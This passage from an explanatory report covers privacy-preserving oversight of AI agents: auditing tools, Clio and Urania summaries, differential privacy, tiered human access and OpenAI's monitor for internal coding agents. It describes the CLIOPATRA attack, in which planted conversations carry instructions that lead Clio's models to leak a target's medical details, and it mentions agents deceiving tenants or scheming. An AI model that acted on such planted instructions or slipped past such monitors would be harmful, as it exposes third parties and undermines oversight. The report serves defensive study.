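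People have already debated this over client-side scanning, in which software on a phone searches the owner's files for illegal material and reports only matches. Abelson and Anderson (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, consider it more invasive than earlier proposals to weaken encryption, even though little or nothing leaves the phone if there is no match. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues instead that scanning can be acceptable in an appropriate context, and that software already analyses data on people's devices for signs of crime.

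Much of the worry about scanning, including in the letting office, concerns what the software could search for next. With one changed instruction, a program that counts mentions of illness could list the tenants who are ill. The office should therefore treat whoever controls the program as the recipient of everything they could get from it. If the office runs the program on its own computer and gives the auditor a count, the auditor receives only that count. But a provider that runs the program and can ask new questions at will has in effect received the emails, even if its staff never open one. The absence of a human reader doesn't by itself justify an information flow. As *You Still See Me* (2024) points out, contextual integrity requires more than technical confidentiality or anonymity.

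### AudAgent

*AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, describes an auditing tool that the user controls. It runs on the user's computer beside an agent and checks the agent's handling of data against a privacy policy while the agent works.

AudAgent first uses several language models to turn the written policy into a list of rules. Each rule specifies a type of data, how the agent may collect it, what the agent may use it for, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. AudAgent keeps the rules that enough models agree on. If four independent models are each right 80% of the time and three of them agree on a rule, the rule has about a 94% chance of being correct. Real models share training data and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower.

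While the agent works, Presidio detects personal data in its messages and tool calls, and AudAgent labels each item with the same kinds of details as the rules contain. It then tracks the item from collection to use to disclosure. Suppose the policy allows the agent to send an email address only to Google Workspace. If the agent sends one to a search service, AudAgent finds no matching permitted step and reports a violation. The user sees a diagram of the agent's exchanges, with risky ones in red, and can have AudAgent block them.

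In one test of AudAgent, a user gave an agent some details about a friend, Bob, including his email address, and asked it to find more and save a full contact profile. Anthropic's privacy policy, which applied to the agent's model, allowed the collection and processing of Bob's data. AudAgent flagged the disclosure of his email address to a search tool only because the researchers had added a rule against it on the user's behalf, so Bob's protection depended on his friend adding such a rule.

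Policies can also omit obvious dangers. Zheng and colleagues examined four companies' policies and found that none explicitly protected American social security numbers, so they gave AudAgent a built-in rule for them. A letting office would have to write its own rules about tenants. AudAgent would also miss whatever Presidio misses, and its display would need to hide the underlying data from the auditor, since it is meant for a user who already has them.

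### How Clio sorts conversations

AudAgent reports individual events, whereas Clio reports patterns across many conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. The table shows what Clio's main stages would do with the letting office's records.

| Stage | What the software does | In the letting office |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facets | A model answers set questions about each conversation, with instructions to omit private details | "A tenant explains late rent, and the agent agrees a new date" |
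| Clustering | A program turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones | The task joins others about late rent |
| Minimum size | The program drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | A group of three tasks about a flood disappears |
| Summaries | A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and short description | "Agreeing later payment dates with tenants" |
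| Privacy check | A model rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the program removes the worst | A description that identifies one building disappears |

Only the first stage needs the full conversations. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category and move to narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions, counting even facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

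Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy and relies on several imperfect layers. To find and stop misuse, Anthropic also has a second version, which omits the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check that help protect people in the research version. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff can link the second version's results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised people may see them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio helped to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

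### Outside researchers without raw access

In a pilot in the spring of 2026, three outside groups used Clio to study Claude's users (Anthropic, 2026). The groups, which were labs at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, designed their own studies. Anthropic ran Clio on its own servers and gave the researchers only the categories and the share of conversations in each.

Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, information that might help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's staff read every description before release, and altered or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the number of descriptions altered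 or removed.

| Group | Conversations analysed | Categories altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code, a coding agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude one question. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. The numbers are small, but an overseer checking whether safeguards work might want those categories. The pilot also left out business customers, so it would not have covered a letting office.

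For an audit, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the categories it planned to publish and a list of the risks it wanted to prevent. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because the category's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the link identified no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

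Even a published percentage can reveal a hidden count. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the error is not visible in the resulting table. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's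 traffic, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading results in the real study.

The appendix describes further errors. Claude will find a fault in every conversation, however small, if the question requires it to name one. It also tends to exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. At that rate, about 300 of the letting office's 10,000 tasks would not clearly fit their groups, 15 times the number of real breaches. Those tests covered only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic has not published comparable figures for questions about a model's behaviour.

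### CLIOPATRA

The Imperial specialists examined finished results. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what happens if an attacker can influence the results beforehand. The paper will appear at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them with the target's and the group reaches the minimum size. The planted text contains instructions that lead Clio's models to include the target's private details in the group's description. The attacker then looks for those details in the published results.

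Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's system. They mixed 1,000 WildChat conversations with invented medical chats, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew that person's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible diseases, and could decline to guess.

When the copy of Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease in 65% of cases, and 98.4% of those answers were correct. When it ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease in 17% of cases and was correct every time. The headline figure of 65% therefore comes from running Clio's design on another company's models.

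The attack also became less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of chats among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, though every disease it extracted was still correct. Annamalai and colleagues gave the automated privacy check 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. The check flagged none of them and gave more than half the highest privacy rating, often because they contained no names.

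Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which questioned its feasibility but acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring mitigations, including better filtering and tighter access restrictions. After the August release, Annamalai's team argued that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack. Their reason was that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn what a study will ask and plant conversations to suit it. The team thinks Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, and cites an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that attackers already do this routinely.

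Anthropic's appendix considers planted conversations, and calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant anything or what questions the study would cover. The planted conversations would also have to get through random sampling and human review. Sampling is a strong defence. If a study used one conversation in 100 and the minimum group size were 50, an attacker would need about 4,900 planted conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1% chance of being included.

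But the appendix considers the outsider who plants conversations separately from the researcher who helps design a study. It doesn't consider someone who does both, as Annamalai and colleagues describe. The Imperial specialists couldn't have tested that case either, because they received the categories after the conversations took place. Before Anthropic published the pilot's results, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted suggested in *Research highlight* that Clio might not need stronger guarantees because the company kept its data internal.

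The letting office has fewer of these defences. It has 10,000 tasks a month, it might analyse all of them, and anyone can add text to its records by sending an email. If it uses a system like Clio, it should keep the results inside the office and have someone read the descriptions before the auditor sees them.

### Differential privacy

A system can also limit mathematically how much its output depends on any one record. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does this by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. A method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two sets of records $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results $E$,

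$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less any result can reveal about whether a particular record was included. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 and $\delta$ is zero, including a record can make a result at most 1.04 times as likely. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit is about 2.7, and when it is 25, the limit is 72 billion, which guarantees almost nothing. $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

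For a simple count, the program adds a random number whose typical size is about $1/\varepsilon$. If the office sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly affects a count of 1,000 tasks but could easily change a count of 20 breaches to 5 or 35.

Urania, a system from Google, applies this to summaries of conversations. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such methods, describes it as a differentially private version of Clio. It works as follows:

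1. A model summarises each conversation, and a program turns the summaries into embeddings.
2. A differentially private clustering method chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The program adds noise to the totals and keeps the most common words.
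5. A model writes each group's description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so planted instructions can't make it copy out a sentence about chemotherapy. At most, an attacker can influence which keywords the model receives, within the limit set by $\varepsilon$.

This protection makes the summaries much less complete. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

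| $\varepsilon$ for clustering | $\varepsilon$ for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

At the strictest setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Rare topics are the most likely to have been lost, and misconduct is usually rare. A model that compared the two systems' summaries rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases, but it scored both systems very low.

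Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With $\varepsilon$ at 25 and Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With $\varepsilon$ at 50 and Qwen models, all were correct. Peter Kairouz helped develop both Urania and the attack, but the results match what the mathematics predicts.

Google has since used Urania with a much smaller $\varepsilon$. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images, with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. A large sample makes such a small $\varepsilon$ practical, because the noise needed to hide one conversation doesn't grow with the number of conversations. The researchers never looked at an image or an individual prompt.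 Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images involved people, and the photos users upload sometimes show their families.

### Whom the guarantee protects

The relatives in those photos are third parties, and the guarantee applies to single conversations rather than to each person recorded in them. Someone who appears in several conversations therefore gets less protection, and how much less follows from the definition.

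Suppose $k$ of the office's records mention the tenant. Let $x_0$ be the full set of records, and remove those $k$ records one at a time until none mentions her, which leaves $x_k$. With $\delta$ at zero, each removal adds another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$:

$$\Pr[M(x_0) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x_1) \in E] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x_k) \in E]$$

The effective $\varepsilon$ for a person who appears in $k$ tasks is therefore $k$ times the published one. People in the letting office's records appear in 15 tasks on average. If the published $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, someone in 15 tasks has an effective $\varepsilon$ of 0.6, and their presence can make a result at most about 1.8 times as likely, which is still reasonable protection. For a tenant in a long dispute who appears in 100 tasks, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 4 and the limit is about 55 times. If the published $\varepsilon$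 is 1, the limit for someone in 15 tasks is about 3.3 million times.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for users, who often have many conversations, and leave it for future research. Solving it would not necessarily help the tenant. If five clerks give the agent all its tasks, hiding one clerk's whole contribution means hiding about 2,000 tasks, and the noise needed to do that would overwhelm nearly every count. Even with that noise, a tenant who had dealt with several clerks would have a weaker guarantee than each clerk.

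Clio's minimum sizes have the same gap, because they count conversations and accounts. Suppose the minimum is 50 tasks from at least three accounts, and three clerks use the agent 60 times to deal with one tenant's arrears. The group meets both minimums, although every task concerns the same person. A description such as "negotiating rent with a tenant during cancer treatment" contains no name, but anyone in the office would know who the tenant was.

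The office can do better by counting the tenants whose health information was repeated needlessly, counting each tenant once however many tasks were involved. One tenant can then change the total by at most one, so the stated $\varepsilon$ applies to the tenant. The program needs consistent codes to group the tasks by person, but the auditor never has to see the codes. The program also has to find everyone mentioned, which the models that Hussain and colleagues tested often failed to do.

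### Rates and single incidents

Differential privacy hides a single act of misconduct by the agent as effectively as it hides a single tenant. If the agent deceived one tenant in one task, the published results must be almost equally likely whether or not that task is in the records, so an auditor could not reliably tell from them that the deception had happened.

A minimum group size has a similar effect. If the minimum is 50, the letting agent's 20 breaches can't form a group, even if they are all of one kind. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. An office that wants to find such cases needs a monitor that passes individual tasks to a person.

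Aggregates are much better at measuring common behaviour, and they can do it even when many of the individual labels are wrong. Suppose the agent repeats health information needlessly in 1,000 of its 10,000 tasks. A program detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,000, which makes 900 correct flags and 450 false ones. The raw rate is 13.5%, but an auditor who knows the program's error rates can recover the true rate $p$:

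$$p = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

The corrected figure is exactly right, yet a third of the flagged tasks contain no fault, and an unflagged task may contain one. The auditor therefore can't tell from the label whether the agent mistreated a particular tenant, and somebody has to open the record to find out. The auditor also needs the two error rates to make the correction, and to measure them a person has to read a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks and compare the labels with the text.

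## Setting tiers of access and the reasons for moving between them

When counts aren't enough to answer a question, the letting office must decide which records people may open, how much of each they see and who must approve it. Under tiered access, most overseers see very little, and anyone who wants a fuller view has to give a reason and get approval.

A monitor can narrow the choice of records considerably. Suppose one reads all 10,000 of the month's tasks and flags 90% of the 20 breaches and 1% of the other tasks:

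$$0.90 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 9{,}980 = 18 + 99.8 \approx 118$$

If reviewers open all 118 records, they see about 354 mentions of third parties instead of 30,000. About 100 of the 118 are false alarms, so the tenants' privacy depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary tasks, reviewers would open about 517 records and see about 1,550 mentions. Catching the last two breaches would add only two records.

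Reviewers will never find those two breaches among the flagged tasks, so they also need a small random sample of unflagged tasks, which they can read in redacted form.

### Five tiers for the letting office

The table sets out a scheme for an office of this size. The time limits and approvers are suggestions, and a larger organisation would probably want more people involved.

| Tier | Who may use it | Reason required | Who approves | How long access lasts | What the office logs about the reader |
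|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts and metadata, such as times, tools and recipients' domains | The auditor | The written audit questions | The manager, once a year | Until the next yearly review | Each query |
| 2. Automated flags: the task number, the step and the suspected breach | The auditor | The monitor has flagged a task | The manager, once a year | 30 days for each flag | Each flag opened, and the decision on it |
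| 3. Redacted record of one task | The auditor or a trained reviewer | A flag that the metadata can't settle, a complaint, or the random draw | The manager, who sets a monthly limit | Seven days | Each record opened, with the reason |
| 4. Full record of one task | One named reviewer | A specific fact that the redacted version lacks | Two people, at least one from outside the audit | One day | Every page opened and every search |
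| 5. Full memory | One named investigator | Evidence that someone has corrupted or misused the memory, or that it is incomplete | The same two people and a data protection adviser | One supervised session | Every entry opened and every search, with a note by the supervisor |

Full memory is the highest tier because it may hold information about all 2,000 people mentioned in the office's records. An investigator who suspects that an email planted a false bank account in the agent's memory should first ask for the entries that came from the email's sender, and ask for the whole memory only if those entries don't explain the payment.

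Tier 2 can reveal private details if the monitor explains its flags in its own words. It may write "the agent told the guarantor about the tenant's cancer", and the auditor then learns the diagnosis before anyone has approved access to it. The office can avoid this by making the monitor choose from a fixed list of breaches, such as "health information sent to a third party".

### Moving up a tier

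In the dispute over the deposit and the inspection date, the metadata show that the agent opened the inspection report six minutes before it wrote to the tenant. The auditor then reads the redacted record, but the software has replaced the dates in both the report and the message with placeholders, so the auditor cannot tell whether they match. The approvers can release just those two dates, and the auditor may never need the full record.

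Asking for a specific fact also keeps the approvers' work manageable. Suppose the redacted records settle 90 of the 118 tasks flagged in a month, leaving 28 requests for full records. At five minutes a request, each approver spends a little over two hours a month. Reviewing requests for all 118 would take nearly ten hours, and an approver with other work to do would be tempted to approve requests without reading them.

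Redaction can hide the cause of a serious case, so reviewers should be able to request more access solely because the redacted version doesn't make sense. The approvers should also pick a few dismissed cases at random each month and have someone other than the original reviewer read them in full.

Access should end automatically. The viewing software can close a record when the reviewer enters a finding or the time limit expires, whichever comes first. A reviewer who needs longer applies again.

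### Limits on use, approval and copying

Approval to open a record should limit what the reviewer may use it for. A reviewer who opens the deposit correspondence may use it to answer the audit question, correct the agent and remedy any harm to the tenant. The office may not use it to decide on the tenancy, assess a clerk's performance or train a model.

The limit is harder to accept when the reviewer notices something unrelated to the audit, such as correspondence showing that the tenant is subletting a room without permission. The lettings staff would like to know, but if the reviewer tells them, the audit of the agent becomes an inspection of the tenants. The office should decide beforehand how to handle such findings, and a sensible rule is to report nothing outside the audit question unless someone's safety is at risk. The drawback is that the office will sometimes miss information about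 its tenants that is in its own records.

Two-person approval helps only if the second person is free to refuse. If both approvers work for the auditor, or want the audit to finish quickly, the second approval adds little. In an office with five clerks, the outside approver could be the firm's accountant or data protection adviser. The approvers read only the request, because reading the record would expose the tenant's email to two more people with each approval.

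The reviewer then reads the full record in a secure reading room, which can be a physical room or a remote desktop that blocks copying, printing and downloading. Only the written finding leaves, after a second person has checked it for names. This stops a reviewer from taking away the records of 2,000 people. It protects a tenant less when the reviewer is a neighbour, who can remember what the email said. Reviewers should therefore declare whom they know before the software assigns them a record, and it can show them the tenant's street or building without the rest of the record.

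### OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents

At OpenAI, people see a staff member's agent session only if an automated monitor flags it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking when the company described it in March. It reads each session's full history, including the model's reasoning and the results of tool calls. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and severity level to anything suspicious.

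The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from unusual or local set-ups. Over five months, it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the safety oversight and security investigation teams. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

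Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, people reviewed at most about one session in 20,000 at this level. At that rate, the letting office's reviewers would open one record every two months instead of 118 a month. The comparison is too favorable to OpenAI's monitor if the monitor misses many cases. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

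The arrangement limits what people read, but OpenAI still controls a monitor that reads everything. Such complete monitoring is easier to justify for employees who write code on a company's systems than for tenants who write to a letting office about their health.

### What providers let their staff read

Providers have similar rules for their customers' records, and these changed quickly in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of many business customers for whom it had agreed to store nothing. The company argued that some misuse becomes visible only when its software compares many requests.

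According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of the company's staff can read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access by a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged a conversation for potential harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or has a legal duty to keep it. A false alarm can therefore affect a tenant, because a stranger may read the email and the provider may keep it for longer.

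*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that OpenAI will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff will not have customers' content to review. The safety checks compatible with this promise looked at one interaction at a time. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. The text would stay on the customer's own systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls.

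Anthropic moved in the same direction two weeks later. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, companies in regulated industries had found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Under Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control and decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention in the meantime. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the 30-day rule still applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

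In both of the new systems, the provider's staff get roughly tier 2 access, and the customer holds everything above it. This removes distant readers who had no part in the tenancy, but the remaining readers work for the office and are the people most likely to know the tenant and make decisions about the flat. The office also gains control of the evidence. If the office has told its agent to deceive tenants, a provider that holds only a signal can't prove this without the office's cooperation. An office that adopts one of these systems therefore needs its own rules for tiers 3 to 5 and someone outside the office to hold checkpoints of the log.

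### Access for researchers and evaluators

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk, such as harm to public health or elections, and explain how they will protect personal information.

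If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which can require the researchers to work in a secure environment. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

The scheme doesn't apply to a letting office, but its division of roles is useful. The researcher states the purpose, the regulator judges it, and the company that holds the data can object but has no veto. At the letting office, the manager sets many of the rules for reading records that might embarrass them. If the agent's honesty is in dispute, the office could let its outside approver decide what an evaluator may see.

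Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly worked with records that involve no customers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning, but this came from test tasks and so exposed no tenant's email. Anthropic's research pilot drew on real users' conversations, but the three groups in it received only categories and percentages. These precedents cover artificial records and the lower tiers, so they offer little guidance on letting an evaluator read a real tenant's full record. An office that allows this should treat it as tier 4, with the evaluator in the reading room and the office's approvers deciding case by case.

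### Emergency access

Sometimes a reviewer can't wait for two signatures. Hospitals have long handled urgent cases through "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions. A clinician can override the normal controls in a true emergency but must give a justification. The system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it afterwards.

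Suppose on a Friday evening the letting agent starts sending tenants' references to the wrong people, and neither approver answers the phone. The clerk on duty should first pause the agent and cancel its credentials, which stops further emails without anyone reading a record. The clerk then needs the recipients' addresses to ask them to delete the emails. Emergency access can show the clerk those addresses and the names of the affected tenants, while the rest of the correspondence stays closed until Monday.

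The same clerk shouldn't be able to keep the access open over the following week. In Australia's national health record system, emergency access to a patient's record lasts up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. For a letting office, 24 hours should be enough. The software can require a written reason before it opens anything, alert both approvers immediately, and put a review in their calendars for the next working day.

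An office can restrict access more tightly than a hospital can. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, cites the principle that most safety-critical systems refuse access in case of doubt, while hospitals allow it. A doctor who can't see a patient's allergy in the record may kill the patient. Very few audits of a letting agent will involve comparable danger, particularly once somebody has switched the agent off.

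### When exceptions become routine

In hospitals, an exception can easily become the ordinary way of opening a record. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that they were no longer exceptional. The log was too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative, to feasibly check for misuse.

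Later figures from Norway are similar. Hystad reports a study of eight hospitals in which staff used the general exception 54,096 times in one month, or for 17% of the records they opened. They used the separate emergency override only 67 times. Exceptions look even more common when counted by patient instead of by opening. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

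Hystad also obtained the figures for one hospital trust in August and September 2013. Its staff used exceptions 33,577 times, 180 of them in emergencies. They usually had to pick a reason from a list to open a record. The most common choice, with 10,031 uses, was "internal control/quality assurance", which covers nearly anything and is uncomfortably close to what an auditor of AI agents would pick. At another hospital, a third of the people who used exceptions most often didn't consciously choose a reason.

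These numbers don't mean that the staff were mostly snooping. Hospital staff in Hystad's survey complained that the system failed to recognise ordinary parts of their work, so they had to override it to do their jobs. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, reaches the same conclusion and proposes designing access around the actual process of care. If the letting office's reviewers keep requesting full records in deposit disputes because the redaction removes dates, the office should leave the dates in for those disputes rather than tell reviewers to make fewer requests, which would only teach them to give vaguer reasons.

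Australia had the opposite pattern, with few overrides but many of them mistaken. ANAO, the country's national audit office, found that monthly emergency access to the national health record system rose from 80 uses in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, still only about 0.1% of all access. The patient had set a restriction for the emergency function to override in only 8.2% of cases. In the rest, staff used the function on records that were already open to them. A low count of emergency uses therefore doesn't show that staff use the function properly.

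The review after each use was also weak. The agency in charge of the system asked for a written explanation each time, but some health providers never answered, and some answers suggested a breach of the law. When ANAO examined the matter, the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

The regulator examined emergency access again several years later. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies, all of which had used emergency access in 2022 according to the central log. Of the 222 that answered a question about how often they had used it, 65% said they hadn't. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Another 89 had a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, but almost half of those kept no such records. Some of this unawareness may be harmless, since a single member of staff may have pressed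 the wrong button once. But an organisation can't review whether its emergency access was justified if it doesn't know the access happened.

With only 28 full records a month, an approver at the letting office can read every line of the access log, whereas one Norwegian hospital recorded more than a million openings in October 2010. The office should keep the log short enough to read in full. If emergency access accounts for more than one or two openings a month, or if approvers never refuse a request, the manager should find out why and change the ordinary rules.

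### Reviewers who misuse their access

Some readers will look at records out of curiosity. In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of hospital staff admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. People under-report this, so the true share may be higher.

Software that searches access logs for unusual behaviour finds far fewer cases. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million openings of patients' records for signs of possible snooping. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and the hospital passed 29 to managers. The program greatly reduced the number of openings that people had to check, but Hystad points out that 29 is hard to reconcile with the surveys and says the difference should be investigated. One likely explanation is that when a nurse opens a single neighbour's record out of curiosity, the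 log entry looks much like one made during normal work.

The letting office's access log should therefore record the stated reason for access as well as the time. An approver can then check whether the reviewer's searches fit that reason. For example, a reviewer with permission to check a deposit dispute would have no need to search for "hospital". Reviewers should know that someone reads the log, since it is useful partly as a deterrent.

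The deterrent can also discourage legitimate access. In one of the Norwegian surveys, 14.7% of staff agreed, at least slightly, that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they ought to have read. A reviewer who fears an accusation of snooping may likewise close a suspicious case without asking for the full record. The office can reduce this risk by promising not to punish a reviewer for a request that the approvers granted, even if the record turns out to contain no breach.

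### Telling the people in the record

A tenant may recognise misuse that an approver would miss. If the reviewer is her former partner, she would recognise his name in an access log, but the accountant who checks the log would have no reason to question it. In Australia's system, patients can look up which organisations have opened their records and ask for a text message or email when someone uses emergency access. Very few patients adjust the settings, though. ANAO reports that by June 2019, patients had set an access code on only 0.1% of records. A letting office that alerts only the tenants who sign up should therefore expect to send very few alerts.

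How much the office tells them should depend on the tier:

- For tiers 1 to 3, a paragraph in the privacy information that every tenant and guarantor receives is enough. It should explain that software checks the agent's work and that people read some redacted records.
- When someone opens a full record, the office should tell the people it concerns once the review has ended, if it already has their contact details.
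- After emergency access, it should tell them within days, because nobody checked the reason beforehand.
- If the review finds that the agent sent a tenant's information to the wrong person, the GDPR requires the office to inform her without undue delay where the error is likely to put her at high risk.

At 28 full records a month, the office would send at most about 84 notices. The daughter mentioned in one line of the tenant's email wouldn't get one because the office has no address for her.

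The notice itself can do harm. If a letter mentions "your messages concerning chemotherapy", a flatmate who opens it could learn something the tenant may have kept private. The notice should give the date, the reason for the review and a name to contact, without describing the messages. The office may need to delay the notice if it suspects that a clerk and a tenant are working together. Someone other than the investigator should approve the delay and set an end date.

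### Checking permission before retrieving memory

Tiers are easier to enforce on logs, where each task has its own record, than on long-term memory, which combines information that different people gave the office in different conversations. A program that searches memory for "late rent" may fetch records of the tenant's illness, another tenant's divorce and a guarantor's debts together.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for agents that applies before the model receives anything. Each memory entry $m$ keeps a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it, its audience $A(m)$. When the agent prepares a new prompt, the software works out the set $V$ of people who will see the conversation, and admits the entry only if all of them belong to its audience:

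$$V \subseteq A(m)$$

If the software can't identify who is in the conversation, it allows only public information, since anyone might be present. The table applies the rule to the chemotherapy entry, which the agent recorded from an exchange between the tenant and the office.

| Current conversation | Who sees it | Does the entry enter the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to the tenant | Office and tenant | Yes |
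| A discussion of the arrears that includes the guarantor | Office, tenant and guarantor | No, because the guarantor was not in the original exchange |
| A reference for the next landlord | Office and landlord | No |
| An audit | Office and auditor | No, unless the office counts the auditor as part of itself |

Liu checks entries before they enter the prompt because a filter on the agent's answers comes too late, after the model has read the private fact. Checking early also keeps withheld entries out of any log that stores whole prompts.

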